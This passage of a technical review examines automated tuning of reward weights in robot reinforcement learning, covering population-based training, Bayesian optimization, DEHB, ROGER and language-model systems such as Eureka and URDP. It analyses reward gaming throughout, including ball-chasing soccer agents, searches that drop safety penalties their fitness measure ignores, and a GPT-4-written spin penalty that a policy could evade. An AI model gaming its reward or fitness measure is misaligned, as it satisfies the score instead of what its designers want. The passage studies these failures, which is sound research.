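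At first the players chased the ball and teammates crowded around it. This earned plenty of reward without being good soccer, a mild case of the policy gaming its reward. The weight on running at the ball then fell quickly relative to the others. Teammates spread out, and passes of more than ten metres, rare at first, became as common as interceptions over the same distance. Because teams that only chase the ball lose matches, the search could reduce this weight without a person first noticing the fault, as tuning by hand would require.

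The penalty for conceding fell toward zero early on and recovered near the end, as the players learned first to score and then to defend. Anyone who stopped the search halfway might have concluded that the penalty was useless. Each reward term also had its own discount factor, which evolved during the search. The players came to value running at the ball only for its immediate effect, but looked further and further ahead for goals.

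Liu and colleagues found a weakness in fitness that depends on opponents when they compared ten earlier teams. Team A won or drew 59.7 percent of its matches against B, B did so in 71.1 percent against C, and C in 65.3 percent against A. Elo ratings put B first and A only fifth, although A did better when the two played each other. When results are circular like this, a team's single rating depends partly on which other teams are in the tournament. A search that uses such a rating as F can promote a different member if the population changes.

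The choice of opponents had a large effect in *Sample Factory* (Petrenko, Huang and colleagues, 2020), which trained two populations of eight agents for duels in the video game *Doom* and evolved their reward weights along with learning settings. One population played against the game's scripted opponents and the other against its own members. Each agent trained for 2.5 billion frames. In 100 matches between the best agent from each population, the self-play agent won 78, lost 3 and tied 19.

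The losing agent had a perfect record against the scripted opponents. Petrenko and colleagues concluded that it had overfitted to one type of opponent. The agents in that population soon won every match, so winning could no longer serve as F, and the researchers ranked them by number of kills instead. An agent can raise that number by getting better at exploiting predictable opponents. In self-play, the opponents improved with the population, so winning remained a useful measure. The two populations differed in their training opponents as well as in F, so the score of 78 to 3 doesn't measure the effect of F alone. It does show that even a perfect F can be a poor predictor of performance outside the conditions in which the search computed it.

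In these games, F is close to what the designers want, because it doesn't matter to them how an agent wins. A walking robot has no opponent to keep the test hard, and its designers care a lot about how it walks.

### Hand and arm tasks in Isaac Gym

*DexPBT* (Petrenko, Allshire and colleagues, 2023) applies the method to robot manipulation in the Isaac Gym simulator. The robot is an arm with a four-fingered hand, and has 23 joints in total. In the three basic tasks, it must pick up an object and hold it at a given spot, throw it into a container, or turn it to a given orientation. The holding and turning tasks also have two-arm versions, in which a single policy controls all 46 joints.

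The reward adds terms for reaching the object, lifting it and bringing it to the target, and subtracts a penalty on joint speed. The reaching and target terms give reward only when the distance drops below its lowest value so far in the attempt, so a policy can't collect reward by hovering near the goal. The researchers designed the terms this way before searching over weights.

Five reward coefficients evolved, together with learning settings such as the discount factor and PPO's clipping range. The program ranked the members every 20 million steps. The top 30 percent continued unchanged, the middle 40 percent kept their networks but had their settings altered, and the bottom 30 percent were replaced with copies from the top group, also with altered settings. Each setting had a 20 percent chance of changing, up or down, by a random factor between 1.1 and 1.5. To make selection less greedy,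 the program replaced no members during the first 200 million steps and exempted each altered member from replacement for the next 50 million.

The natural fitness function is N, the number of successes in a row, up to 50. But a success initially means coming within 7.5 centimetres of the target, and the program tightens this tolerance ε in steps to 1 centimetre as a policy improves. A member with a loose tolerance would look better than it is. For the tasks with the 1-centimetre standard, Petrenko and colleagues therefore used

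F = (7.5 − ε)/6.5 + 0.01 × N, while ε is above 1 cm

F = 1 + N, once ε has reached 1 cm

Scoring puts precision first, and the number of successes matters only after that. A member with five successes at 4.25 centimetres scores 0.55, and one with twenty at 1 centimetre scores 21.

The researchers compared the best member of an eight-member population with the best of eight independent PPO runs, using about the same amount of computing. The population did better on all five tasks, and the independent runs achieved almost nothing on three of them. In one-armed reorientation, none of the independent runs reached the 1-centimetre tolerance. In the two-armed version, the population's best member had nearly 40 successes in a row. Larger populations did better still. With up to 32 members and twice as many steps each, the best one-armed policy exceeded 42 successes in a row. The best agent in the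 largest population sometimes put the object on the table, turned it and picked it up again, which is slower but makes a drop less likely.

These are large gains on difficult tasks, but the networks, the learning settings and the reward coefficients all changed together, so the comparison doesn't show how much the reward contributed. The coefficients of the best agent in one two-armed experiment suggest that it may not have been much:

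| Reward coefficient | Initial value | Evolved value |
|---|---|---|
| Reaching for the object | 50 | 74.8 |
| Lifting it | 20 | 22.1 |
| Bonus once lifted | 300 | 414.4 |
| Moving it to the target | 200 | 263.5 |
| Bonus for success | 1,000 | 1,322.7 |

All five coefficients rose by 10 to 50 percent, and the ratios between them changed only moderately. Petrenko and colleagues do not list the penalty on joint speed among the evolving coefficients. If it kept its initial value, its weight relative to the success bonus fell by about a quarter.

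They warn that their policies control the robot aggressively, at the limits of what it can do, and could damage real equipment. F counts successes and does not measure joint speed, so a search that exploited F could produce this fault. PPO might also produce it under the initial weights if the speed penalty was too small. Telling which happened would require comparing joint speeds with and without evolution.

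### Evolution between complete runs

An older approach evolves rewards only between training runs, keeping each one fixed for a complete run. It needs far more computing, but it produces a reward that others can reuse. Niekum, Barto and Spector used this approach in 2010 with genetic programming, which evolves the reward as a small program, not just a list of weights.

In *Learning Navigation Behaviors End-to-End with AutoRL*, Chiang, Faust and colleagues (2018) applied it at Google to a wheeled robot that finds its way through offices with a laser scanner. For driving to a nearby goal, the reward has six terms, including the distance to the goal, collisions, turning speed and clearance from obstacles. F is the share of attempts that reach the goal. The search used CMA-ES, the evolutionary method that Metoyer later tried on grid worlds. It ran 1,000 trials, 100 at a time, and each took about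 12 hours. A second search then used the reward found by the first to choose the size of the neural network. Chiang and colleagues report that training 1,000 agents takes 12 days.

They compared the result with a hand-tuned policy, first in the training environment and then in three larger buildings that neither policy had seen:

| Task | Measure | AutoRL | Hand-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving to a goal | F in training | 0.90 | 0.54 |
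| Driving to a goal | Success in new buildings | 89% | 86.5% |
| Following a path | F in training | 0.56 | 0.26 |
| Following a path | Success in new buildings | 98.7% | 88.3% |

On the first task, the winning policy's lead over the hand-tuned policy shrinks from 36 points in training to 2.5 in new buildings. The longer attempts allowed in the new buildings are a likelier reason than selection among many trials. The extra time would help the hand-tuned policy, which was slow because it twirled, alternating between forward and reverse motion, and so took long paths. Selection inflates the winner's training score, but it can't explain why the hand-tuned policy did so much better in the new buildings than in training.

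The twirling also shows how F can discourage a fault it doesn't measure. The search kept a penalty on turning, although F does not count it, and the resulting policy drove smoothly forward. The laser scanner doesn't cover the area behind the robot, so a policy that often reverses hits more obstacles and reaches fewer goals.

The path-following search may have a loophole. F there is the share of waypoints the robot reaches, meaning those it comes within a set radius of. The search also tuned this radius. Unless the researchers scored every candidate with the same radius, a wider one would have raised F with no change in the driving. However, the ten-point lead in new buildings suggests that the improvement was mostly real.

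Faust, Francis and Mehta (2019), in *Evolving Rewards to Automate Reinforcement Learning*, repeated the reward search on four standard simulated tasks. An ant and a two-legged walker had to travel, and a humanoid had to run in one task and stand up in another. Faust and colleagues searched over three or four weights per task, with up to 1,000 trials, and used a form of Bayesian optimization to choose each new candidate. They trained with both PPO and soft actor-critic (SAC), another common learning algorithm. As a baseline, they used the same optimizer to tune the learning settings while leaving the reward unchanged. Unlike the DexPBT comparison, this one separates the effect of the reward from that of the learning settings. With SAC, tuning the reward beat the baseline on every task, by 489 percent on the running humanoid. With PPO, it beat the baseline on only two of the four tasks.

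For the standing task, Faust and colleagues first considered an F that counts only full success, which means raising the body to about 1.4 metres. Few agents reached that height. Most stopped at heights such as 0.4 or 0.75 metres, and a pass-or-fail measure scores all of these as zero, which leaves the search no way to rank them. They used the height reached instead.

Each search ran twice, once with a simple objective F, either distance or height, and once with the benchmark's standard return, a weighted sum that also counts effort and impacts. Each winner was then scored by the measure used in the other search. The simple F did about as well overall as the standard return, and on the running humanoid it produced the policies that traveled farthest. Videos showed differences that the scores did not. In the standing task with SAC, the search on the standard return found the only policy that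 stood up fully, but it kept falling down and getting up again. The search on height found one that rose steadily to a crouch. The repeated falling and rising may be a case of gaming, if each rise added more to the return than each fall subtracted, or the policy may have been unable to keep its balance.

The weights that Faust and colleagues publish allow a direct test of whether a search will drop any penalty that F ignores. The standard return counts control effort, but the simple F does not. If the search drops such penalties, the ratio of the weight on effort to the weight on the main achievement should be lower under the simple F than under the standard return.

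| Task | Algorithm | Effort ÷ achievement, simple F | Effort ÷ achievement, standard return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | SAC | 0.45 | 3.34 |
| Walker | SAC | 2.11 | 3.92 |
| Humanoid, standing | SAC | 4.53 | 1.95 |
| Humanoid, running | SAC | 1.09 | 0.64 |
| Ant | PPO | 0.75 | 1.16 |
| Walker | PPO | 0.07 | 2.60 |
| Humanoid, standing | PPO | 1.30 | 1.37 |
| Humanoid, running | PPO | 2.53 | 0.80 |

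The ratio is lower under the simple F in five of the eight cases, and for the walker with PPO the penalty nearly disappears. But for the running humanoid the ratio is higher with both algorithms. The most likely explanation is that limiting effort helps a body with many joints learn to stay upright, so the search keeps the penalty because it increases the distance. Each figure comes from a single winning candidate, and candidates with quite different weights may have scored almost as well, so the smaller differences could easily be due to chance.

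## Simulation experiments with Bayesian optimization and other tuners that save training runs

The evolved navigation rewards needed a thousand complete training runs for one task, which is more than most laboratories can carry out. Bayesian optimization needs fewer because it uses every earlier result to choose which weights to try next. Other tuners reduce training by stopping weak candidates early, or by replacing the outer search with a rule that adjusts the weights during a single run.

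### How Bayesian optimization picks the next weights

The method fits a statistical model, usually a Gaussian process, to the fitness scores collected so far. For any weights not yet tried, the model gives a predicted fitness μ and a standard deviation σ for the uncertainty of that prediction. It assumes that similar weights produce similar fitness. A common choice for the correlation between two scores is

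correlation = exp(−d²/(2ℓ²))

where d is the distance between the two settings and ℓ, the length scale, determines how quickly the correlation fades.

Suppose fitness averages 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.2, ℓ corresponds to a tenfold change in a weight, and a weight of 0.01 has scored 0.80. Fitness at a weight of 0.02 has a correlation of 0.96 with fitness at 0.01, so the model predicts 0.79 with an uncertainty of 0.06. At a weight of 1, a hundred times the one tried, the correlation is 0.14 and the model predicts 0.54 with an uncertainty of 0.20, which is close to the average and standard deviation it started with.

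An acquisition rule then combines μ and σ into one number for each untried setting, and the search trains a policy under the setting with the highest number. Expected improvement, which Močkus proposed in 1974, is the average amount by which a candidate should beat the best score so far, f*, with a worse result counted as zero:

EI = (μ − f*)Φ(z) + σφ(z), where z = (μ − f*)/σ

Here Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z, and φ(z) is the height of the bell curve at z. Suppose the best score so far is 0.70.

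| Candidate | μ | σ | z | Chance of beating 0.70 | Expected improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 0.72 | 0.02 | 1 | 84% | 0.022 |
| Uncertain | 0.65 | 0.15 | −0.33 | 37% | 0.038 |

The safe candidate will probably beat the best score so far, but only by a little. The search tries the uncertain candidate instead because it could beat that score by a lot, though it probably won't. The search then adds the new score to the data, refits the model and chooses again.

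A simpler rule picks the candidate with the highest μ + βσ. With β = 1 it also chooses the uncertain candidate, but with β below about 0.54 it chooses the safe one, so the choice depends on β, which a person has to set.

### Why reward weights are a hard case

Bayesian optimization works best with few parameters. *A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning and Robot Learning* (Stenger, Brunzema and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 110 studies that used it on physical machines. They write that a conventional controller typically leaves fewer than ten parameters to tune, and that tens of experiments may then be enough. The twelve-term running reward leaves eleven weights to tune. If one trial is informative about half the range of each weight, it covers a quarter of the space with two weights but 1/2,048 of it with eleven. Fitting a separate length scale for each weight helps because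 it can identify weights that hardly matter, but it takes more data.

Training runs are also noisy, but standard expected improvement treats f* as exact. If one lucky run had put the best score at 0.80, the safe candidate's expected improvement would drop to almost nothing, although it might really be the better reward. Stenger and colleagues advise against the standard form for noisy problems and recommend returning the setting with the best predicted score, not the best observed one, which partly corrects for overfitting by the search. In the earlier example of eighty noisy candidates, a Gaussian process given the size of the noise would predict the winner's true quality of about 1.7, not its score of 3.4. However, the usual model assumes that noise follows the same bell curve for every setting, while some rewards train reliably and others fail completely on one seed in three.

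Large differences in size between weights also make the search harder. In *Bridging the Gap* (2026), on training legged robots, the weights for one humanoid range from 200 to 0.00000015. If a search draws a weight evenly between 0 and 0.001, nine draws in ten land above 0.0001. Searches usually use the logarithm of the weight instead, which gives each factor of ten an equal share of the draws. *TurboMPC* (2026), on a controller for a racing car, tunes the controller's cost weights this way and ties the weights on several torques together so that there are fewer to tune. A weight on this scale never reaches zero, as with the multiplication in population-based training.

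Basic Bayesian optimization runs one trial at a time and refits its model after each. This is well worth doing when a trial takes a day, but less so when training takes four minutes and a graphics card can run many trials at once.

### A precursor: cost weights for a walking humanoid

Yeganegi, Khadiv and colleagues (2019), in *Robust Humanoid Locomotion Using Trajectory Optimization and Sample-Efficient Learning*, tuned cost weights for a simulated humanoid 1.37 metres tall. A planner chose the robot's path and footsteps by minimizing a weighted sum of three costs, and a second controller worked out the joint torques. The first cost was the error in walking speed. The second, with weight β, grew as the pressure under the foot moved away from the foot's center, where tipping is least likely. The third, with weight γ, was the amount of friction the plan required. No policy learned from the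 weighted sum, so this was not reward learning.

The fitness function F was the error in walking speed in a full-body simulation plus a penalty for falling, so lower was better. Because F left out both safety costs, the study is another test of whether a search drops such penalties. The search could set β and γ anywhere from 0 to 1,000 and started with both at 1,000.

| Conditions in the simulation | Chosen β (tipping) | Chosen γ (slipping) | Trials needed |
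|---|---|---|---|
| No disturbance | 0 | 0 | 39 |
| Pushes | 150 | 97 | 21 |
| Slippery floor | 0 | 120 | 75 |
| Pushes and slippery floor | 77 | 427 | 25 |

Without disturbances, the search removed both safety costs. Yeganegi and colleagues had already shown in a separate simulation that a robot with those weights fell when pushed sideways with 60 newtons for 0.2 seconds, but kept walking with β at 70. When the search's own simulation included pushes, falling made F worse, so the search kept the costs that prevented falls. On the slippery floor it still dropped the tipping cost, because nothing there pushed the robot. This agrees with Metoyer's conclusion from grid worlds that a search selects only against failures that occur in its environment.

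The search usually found a decent setting within twenty trials. When the researchers gave forward and sideways motion separate weights, for a total of six, the search found better settings in every case with disturbances. They reported scores only on the disturbances they had tuned each setting for, so weights tuned for one set of pushes might do badly on another.

### Tuning reward weights and learning settings together

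A search over reward weights alone keeps the learning settings fixed, but the best weights may depend on those settings. Dierkes, Hoos and colleagues tested this on a simulated moon lander in *Combining Automated Optimisation of Hyperparameters and Reward Shape* (2024). They varied one learning setting and one reward weight at a time over a grid of 10,000 combinations, with ten PPO runs for each. The best weight on distance to the landing pad changed greatly with the learning settings, while the best weight on tilting hardly changed.

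They then tuned both kinds of number at once with DEHB, a method that combines evolution with early stopping and does not use a Gaussian process. It trains many candidates for a ninth of the full length, continues with the best for a third, and trains only the best of those in full. Nine short runs, three medium ones and one full one take as much training as three full runs, whereas training all nine candidates in full would take nine. Like the frequent comparisons in population-based training, this method may drop a reward that starts slowly.

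A search had a budget equal to 133 full training runs with PPO or 80 with SAC. For each reward weight, the researchers rounded the default up to the next power of ten and searched evenly from zero to that value, on the view that designers know roughly how much a term matters but not the exact ratio. F was landing time for the lander, distance traveled for a four-legged ant and a humanoid, and the amount of dirt wiped off a table for a robot arm. They ran each search five times and trained ten new policies with each winner. These are the median scores:

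| Task | Algorithm | Nothing tuned | Reward weights tuned | Learning settings tuned | Both tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lander (lower is better) | PPO | 273 | 287 | 265 | 234 |
| Lander (lower is better) | SAC | 208 | 175 | 194 | 177 |
| Ant | PPO | 6,785 | 6,706 | 8,111 | 8,049 |
| Humanoid | PPO | 4,196 | 4,464 | 4,826 | 5,433 |
| Humanoid | SAC | 3,273 | 5,284 | 4,881 | 6,033 |
| Wiping (maximum 142) | SAC | 101 | 108 | 132 | 136 |

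Tuning the learning settings and reward weights together helped the humanoid most. On the other tasks, it roughly matched the better of the two separate searches, which is still useful because nobody knows beforehand which search will do better. With PPO, the learning settings mattered more than the reward weights on all three tasks.

A simpler search over the reward weights may have been enough. In another version, DEHB tuned the learning settings while each trial drew its reward weights at random. On the humanoid with SAC, this version scored 5,913, achieving 90 percent of the improvement over tuning the learning settings alone that DEHB achieved by tuning everything. With PPO, it achieved about half.

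Dierkes and colleagues also tried an F that penalizes inconsistency by subtracting the standard deviation of a policy's scores across attempts from their average. A policy that averages 6,000 with a standard deviation of 720 scores 5,280 and ranks below one that averages 5,900 with a standard deviation of 60. On the humanoid with SAC and both kinds of number tuned, the penalty cut the spread from 12 percent of the average to 1 percent, and the average rose slightly, to 6,103. The ant also became more consistent and travelled only slightly less far. On the wiping task, the average fell from 136 to 130 and the spread rose from 8 to 10 percent.

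Unusually for this literature, the study also scored the finished policies by each benchmark's reference reward, which the search over weights did not use. On the humanoid, the gains also appeared in this score. On the wiping task, tuning the reward weights alone raised the amount wiped from 101 to 108 but lowered the reference-reward score from 108 to 77.

Dierkes and colleagues traced the disagreement to the reference reward, although it looks like gaming by the search. The reference reward rewards the arm for staying in contact with the table, so a policy that leaves some dirt and keeps touching the table until time runs out can score higher than one that finishes quickly. The policy with the lower reference score did the task better. A held-out measure can therefore reveal a disagreement, but someone still has to look at the behavior to find out which measure is wrong.

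The wiping search may also have had a drawback. In the best reward it found, the penalty for pressing too hard, relative to the reward for wiping, was about a third of its default, while the relative penalty for arm collisions was five times its default. Collisions lower F because they interrupt the wiping, but pressing too hard may not lower it. The study did not report how hard the arm pressed.

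The other published weights resemble those of Faust and colleagues. On the ant with SAC, the ratio of the effort penalty to the distance reward fell from 0.5 to 0.05. On the humanoid, it rose from 0.08 to 0.10 with PPO and 0.12 with SAC, which again suggests that the penalty helps a humanoid stay upright. Compared with tuning the learning settings alone, tuning the reward weights as well reduced the ant's distance by 1 percent and its score on the reference reward, which counts effort, by 6 percent. The larger drop in the reference score suggests that the lighter penalty had a drawback, but part of the gap is expected because the policies with the higher score had trained on the reference reward.

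*ORSO* (Zhang, Hong and colleagues, 2024) saves runs more flexibly. It starts with a fixed set of candidate rewards and one policy for each, and decides step by step which policy to train next. The selection rule analyzed in the paper trains a weak candidate only until its accumulated shortfall equals that of the best one, then moves on. The proof of efficiency assumes that one candidate is ahead of the others throughout, so it does not cover a good reward that starts slowly. Under the same limit on training steps in Isaac Gym, ORSO's policies scored 56 percent higher on average than those from a Eureka-style selection, which trains every candidate for equally long. ORSO matched rewards written by experts with up to eight times less computing.

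The experiments used the task's own score, F, both to select rewards and to make the final comparison. For the ant and humanoid, F rewards running fast and, as Zhang and colleagues point out, does not measure upright posture or smooth movement. Faster selection therefore finds the reward with the highest F sooner, but that reward may not make the robot move well.

### A language model for the terms, Bayesian optimization for the weights

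Eureka's language model chooses both the reward terms and the numbers in them. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty-aware Reward Design Process*, argue that language models are good at choosing terms but poor at choosing numbers. They found that Eureka's results sometimes got worse from one round to the next, and in 75 percent of these cases the model had changed only the numbers. On a humanoid task, the model kept returning to the same few settings and never converged.

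Their system, URDP, divides the work:

1. A language model, DeepSeek-V3, writes a batch of reward functions.
2. The program gives each term an uncertainty score, which is the share of the batch that lacks a near-identical term. A term that appears in twelve of sixteen functions scores 0.25, and one that appears only once scores 0.94.
3. The program discards functions whose terms duplicate those of another.
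4. Bayesian optimization tunes the weights of each remaining function, with more trials for functions that contain unusual terms.
5. The language model revises the terms, with instructions to leave the numbers alone.

The uncertainty scores also change the optimization. Each term's score sets its length scale in the Gaussian process, and the acquisition rule discourages large changes to the weights of rare terms, on the reasoning that F should vary smoothly with those weights. This is a bold assumption, because how often a language model proposes a term is weak evidence of how sensitive the robot is to its weight. Using the scores still seems to have helped somewhat in the experiments. On the Isaac Gym tasks, URDP did at least as well as a version with ordinary Bayesian optimization, with 20 percent fewer trials. Both did better than a version in which the language model tuned the weights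 separately from the terms. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from tuning the weights with an optimizer, and less from the uncertainty scores.

Yang and colleagues tested URDP on 35 tasks from three benchmarks. F was the success rate or, for Isaac Gym, the benchmark's own task score. The table compares it with Eureka and with human-written rewards:

| Benchmark | Human | Eureka | URDP | Training runs, Eureka | Training runs, URDP |
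|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isaac Gym, 9 tasks (normalized score) | 1.00 | 1.61 | 3.42 | 69 | 40 |
| Two-handed manipulation, 20 tasks (success rate) | 0.46 | 0.47 | 0.68 | 80 | 58 |
| ManiSkill2, 6 tasks (success rate) | 0.43 | 0.45 | 0.79 | 99 | 32 |

The scores come from a comparison with equal numbers of training runs. The last two columns show how many runs each method needed to reach its own best result.

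The success rates are stronger evidence than the normalized scores. The normalized score is 0 for training directly on F and 1 for the human reward, so it can be very large when the raw scores of those two are close. If training on F scores 5.0, the human reward 5.5 and a searched reward 8.0, the normalized score is 6. One such task can account for much of a nine-task average. The paper also reports a 132 percent gain over Eureka on Isaac Gym, although its own averages imply 113 percent.

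URDP keeps the weights with the best observed score, which Stenger and colleagues warn against when scores are noisy. The final scores use the same F as the search, with no held-out measure, so the experiments don't show whether the better-scoring robots also move better. For a task with a robot hand, the language model proposed a penalty on angular velocity that human designers had not used. Removing it lowered F, so here too a penalty that F doesn't count helped the robot learn.

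### Limits in place of weights

A designer can also protect an omitted quantity by setting a limit on it. Stenger and colleagues describe tuning a controller to follow a path with as little energy as possible. Unless the search also limits the path-following error, the best solution is to set every controller parameter to zero, so that the machine does nothing. Constrained Bayesian optimization fits a second model to estimate the probability that a candidate will stay within the limit, and multiplies expected improvement by that probability. If the uncertain candidate above had a 50 percent chance of staying within a limit and the safe one 95 percent, their scores would become 0.019 and 0.021, and the search would try the safe one.

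*Gain Tuning Is Not What You Need* (Srisuchinnawong and Manoonpong, 2025) applies limits inside a single training run, without an outer search or an F. Its method, ROGER, divides a total weight of 1 between the main reward and the penalties at every time step. Each penalty's weight is the squared ratio of its current value to its limit, and the main reward gets the rest. If the squared ratios add up to more than 1, the main reward gets no weight and the penalties share the total in proportion to their squared ratios.

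Suppose a walking robot may tilt by at most 0.2 radians, about eleven degrees, in either direction. If it is rolling sideways by 0.1 radians and pitching forward by 0.04, the weights are 0.25 for roll, 0.04 for pitch and 0.71 for speed. If the roll reaches 0.2, speed has zero weight until the robot steadies itself. The method calculates these values with a margin of three standard deviations to allow for random variation in the robot's movements while it explores.

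The main test trained a simulated Unitree B1, a 60-kilogram quadruped, for 500 episodes. Srisuchinnawong and Manoonpong chose the settings of the competing methods by grid search.

| Method | Final speed | Tilt during training |
|---|---|---|
| Speed reward only | about 0.6 m/s | over 30 degrees |
| Fixed penalty weights | about 0.3 m/s | 3 violations in 25,000 steps |
| CRPO, which switches to the penalties alone near a limit | about 0.3 m/s | no violations in 25,000 steps |
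| ROGER | 0.6 m/s | 1 violation in 50,000 steps |

The paper reports that ROGER's speed was 50 percent higher than that of the two other cautious methods, but by the paper's own figures it was double. An F that counted only speed could not have distinguished ROGER's policy from the one that tilted more than 30 degrees. The comparison measured no qualities of the gait except speed and the two angles that had limits. In five trials of about an hour each, a physical B1 learned to walk from scratch without falling. It took short steps and barely lifted its feet, which helped it stay within the limits.

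A standard simulated one-legged hopper trained with PPO traveled 20 percent farther with ROGER than with the reference reward, using 57 percent less torque and tilting 59 percent less. The hopper is less stable than the quadruped, and ROGER could not guarantee that it would stay upright. Stricter limits also slowed learning.

Someone still has to choose the limit. In the earlier speed example, where the true value was v − 0.25v², capping the cost v² at 4 produces the ideal speed of 2 even if the reward counts only speed. Capping it at 16 produces a speed of 4 and a true value of 0, the same result as setting the penalty weight to half its correct value. But a limit is easier for a designer to interpret than a weight. An engineer can say how far a heavy robot may safely lean, but has no similar way to judge whether the weight on leaning should be 0.1 or 0.6.

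The designer also has to know which quantities to limit. When Srisuchinnawong and Manoonpong gave the hopper only the torque limit, it tilted about as much as it did under the reference reward. With only the tilt limit, it used about as much torque as it did under that reward. In each case, the quantity without a limit served as a held-out measure.

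## Simulation experiments in which a language model writes the reward

URDP uses an optimizer to set the weights because its designers found language models poor at choosing numbers. Three systems from 2023 instead relied on a language model for the numbers. They differ in how much of the reward people wrote beforehand and in whether a person or a fitness function judged the result.

### From a template to a program

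Yu, Gileadi and colleagues (2023), in *Language to Rewards for Robotic Skill Synthesis*, gave a language model a fixed set of reward terms and let it choose their settings. A first model expands a short request, such as making a quadruped sit, into a fuller description of the motion by filling in the blanks of a template. A second model turns that description into code that sets the weights and targets. The reward is

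r = −(w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + wₙcₙ)

where each cost cᵢ measures how far some quantity, such as body height, is from a target that the model also chooses. With a weight of 2 and a target height of 0.5 metres, a robot standing at 0.3 metres loses 0.4 per step.

A planner uses this reward to recompute the robot's next movements at every control step, without training a policy, so a person can watch the result at once and ask for corrections. Yu and colleagues tested the system on 17 tasks with a simulated quadruped and a simulated arm with a robot hand. It reliably handled 90 percent of the tasks, compared with 50 percent for a system in which the model called ready-made movements. Without the template, the model often rewarded an open drawer but left out the reward for moving the hand toward the handle. Yu and colleagues note that fixed terms make the system more stable but less flexible, so it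 cannot, for example, produce a reward that changes over time.

In *Text2Reward*, Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 write the whole reward as a program. The prompt outlined the robot and the objects in Python and listed some useful functions. On 13 of 17 manipulation tasks, policies trained on GPT-4's rewards roughly matched or beat policies trained on the benchmarks' expert rewards in how well and how fast they learned, even though the researchers had tuned the learning settings for the expert rewards.

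In a cube-picking task, GPT-4's reward had much the same structure as the expert's but different weights, and it worked better. In a door-opening task, GPT-4 left out the expert's final stage, which rewarded steadying the door, and the policy learned faster. Xie and colleagues describe this as finishing the task in a slightly different manner, but a designer who wanted a steady door could consider the omission a loss. A search that ranked rewards by learning speed would have ranked GPT-4's version higher.

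Text2Reward trains a policy on one reward at a time and does not search automatically over reward terms and weights. A person who has watched the policy can ask for changes to the reward. Eureka, which appeared a month later, automated these revisions.

### Eureka's search, round by round

Ma and colleagues give GPT-4 a description of the task, general advice on writing rewards, and the part of the simulator's source code that computes the robot's observations. For the humanoid, this code names quantities such as the torso's position and velocity and the angles of the joints. A script removes the rest of the code, so GPT-4 has no existing reward to copy. It sees the values of F but not the formula. The search then runs as follows:

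1. GPT-4 writes 16 rewards independently of one another.
2. PPO trains one policy under each reward whose code runs.
3. The program scores each candidate by F. In the published examples, the score is the highest F that the policy reached at any point in training.
4. GPT-4 receives the round's best reward, with statistics from its training run, and writes 16 revisions.
5. After five rounds, the search returns the highest-scoring reward from any round.

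Ma and colleagues ran the whole procedure five times for each task, so a task could use up to 400 candidates.

Writing 16 rewards at once protects against faulty code. If half of GPT-4's rewards failed to run, all 16 would fail together in only about one round in 65,000. In practice, at least one of the 16 worked in the first round of every task.

The selection is greedy. GPT-4 writes each new round of candidates from the previous round's winner, without access to the other fifteen candidates or to earlier rounds. The program stores the best reward so far, but the next round always starts from the latest winner, even if that one scored lower. Each candidate gets only one training run, which adds to the risk of building on a reward that won by chance.

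### Reward reflection

A single fitness score doesn't show GPT-4 which term to change. Eureka therefore requires every reward to return its terms separately and tracks the average value of each at ten points in training. It then gives GPT-4 a text, called reward reflection, that lists these values along with F and the length of the attempts.

The prompt also contains three rules for interpreting the numbers. If the success rate stays near zero, GPT-4 must rewrite the whole reward. If a term hardly changes during training, GPT-4 may rescale it, rewrite it or discard it. If a term is much larger than the others, GPT-4 "must re-scale its value to a proper range". This last rule is the closest Eureka comes to an explicit method for setting weights.

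A search on the humanoid illustrates these rules. The winner of the second round had two terms, exp(speed) and exp(torso height). During training the speed term rose from 1 to 204, while the height term stayed near 3.3. GPT-4 concluded that the height term had little effect. It divided speed by 5 and height by 10 inside the exponentials, so the speed and height that had given 204 and 3.3 would now give about 2.9 and 1.1. At those values, a small gain in height counted about twelve times as much as before, relative to a small gain in speed. GPT-4 also added a penalty on large actions. With these changes, F rose from 3.79 to 4.37.

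F for the humanoid measures only progress, but GPT-4 still proposed the new penalty on effort, and the reward that contained it scored highest in its round. This is slight evidence against the idea that a search removes whatever F doesn't measure. The weights that Faust and colleagues found for a running humanoid support the same conclusion.

The rule about terms that hardly change is more worrying, because the statistics look the same for a term that has no effect and for a limit that the robot obeys. In both cases, the prompt suggests discarding the term as one option. The height term may have been steady because the robot held its torso at a steady height, as the term was meant to encourage. A collision penalty would also stay at zero in a robot that had learned never to collide. GPT-4 kept the height term here, but the rule could remove a safety term even if F did count safety, and the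 search would correct the mistake only if F then fell.

### One edit in detail

The Eureka paper's main example of an edit changes a reward for the Shadow Hand, a five-fingered robot hand that must turn an object to a target orientation. In the table, d is the difference between the object's orientation and the target, x is the distance in metres between the fingertips and the object, and s is how fast the object spins, in radians per second.

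| Part of the reward | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Rotation term | exp(−20d) | exp(−30d) |
| Distance term | x | exp(−10x) |
| Spin penalty | none | exp(−5(s − 0.5)) if s is above 0.5, otherwise 0 |
| Total | rotation + distance | 0.5 × rotation + 0.3 × distance − 0.2 × spin penalty |

The change from 20 to 30 makes the rotation term stricter. Before weighting, the term falls from 0.47 to 0.32 for an object 45 degrees from its target and stays at 1 for a perfectly aligned object.

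The new distance term corrects an error in the original, which rewarded the hand more the farther its fingertips were from the object. The edited term gives a reward of 0.61 when the fingertips are 5 centimetres away and 0.14 when they are 20 centimetres away.

The spin penalty introduces a new error because it shrinks as the object spins faster. It is 0.2 just above the threshold of 0.5 radians per second, 0.016 at 1 and about 0.0001 at 2. A policy can therefore avoid the penalty by spinning the object quickly.

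GPT-4 made the same mistake in another search on this task, with a threshold of 5 radians per second. Its stated reason was that the penalty would encourage stable spinning. The rotation term stayed the same, and the penalty is almost zero by 5.5 radians per second, so the edit changed the reward only in a narrow band of speeds. F still rose from 9.29 to 10.43, but much of the rise could be luck because each score comes from a single training run.

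Ma and colleagues say that Eureka's rewards are easier for a person to inspect than the benchmark's human-written code, which contains many disabled lines left over from earlier attempts. The rewards are short and clearly labeled, but the same model wrote both the labels and the formulas. Someone who read only the label "angular velocity penalty" would wrongly think that this reward discouraged fast spinning. Selection by F removes such errors only if they lower the score.

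### What the fitness functions count

Ma and colleagues took the fitness functions from the benchmarks. Most of them fit on one line:

| Task | F | Examples of what F leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Ant and humanoid running forward | Distance gained in each step | Effort, posture, gait |
| ANYmal following a commanded velocity | Minus the errors in velocity and turning rate | Torque, smoothness, how the feet land |
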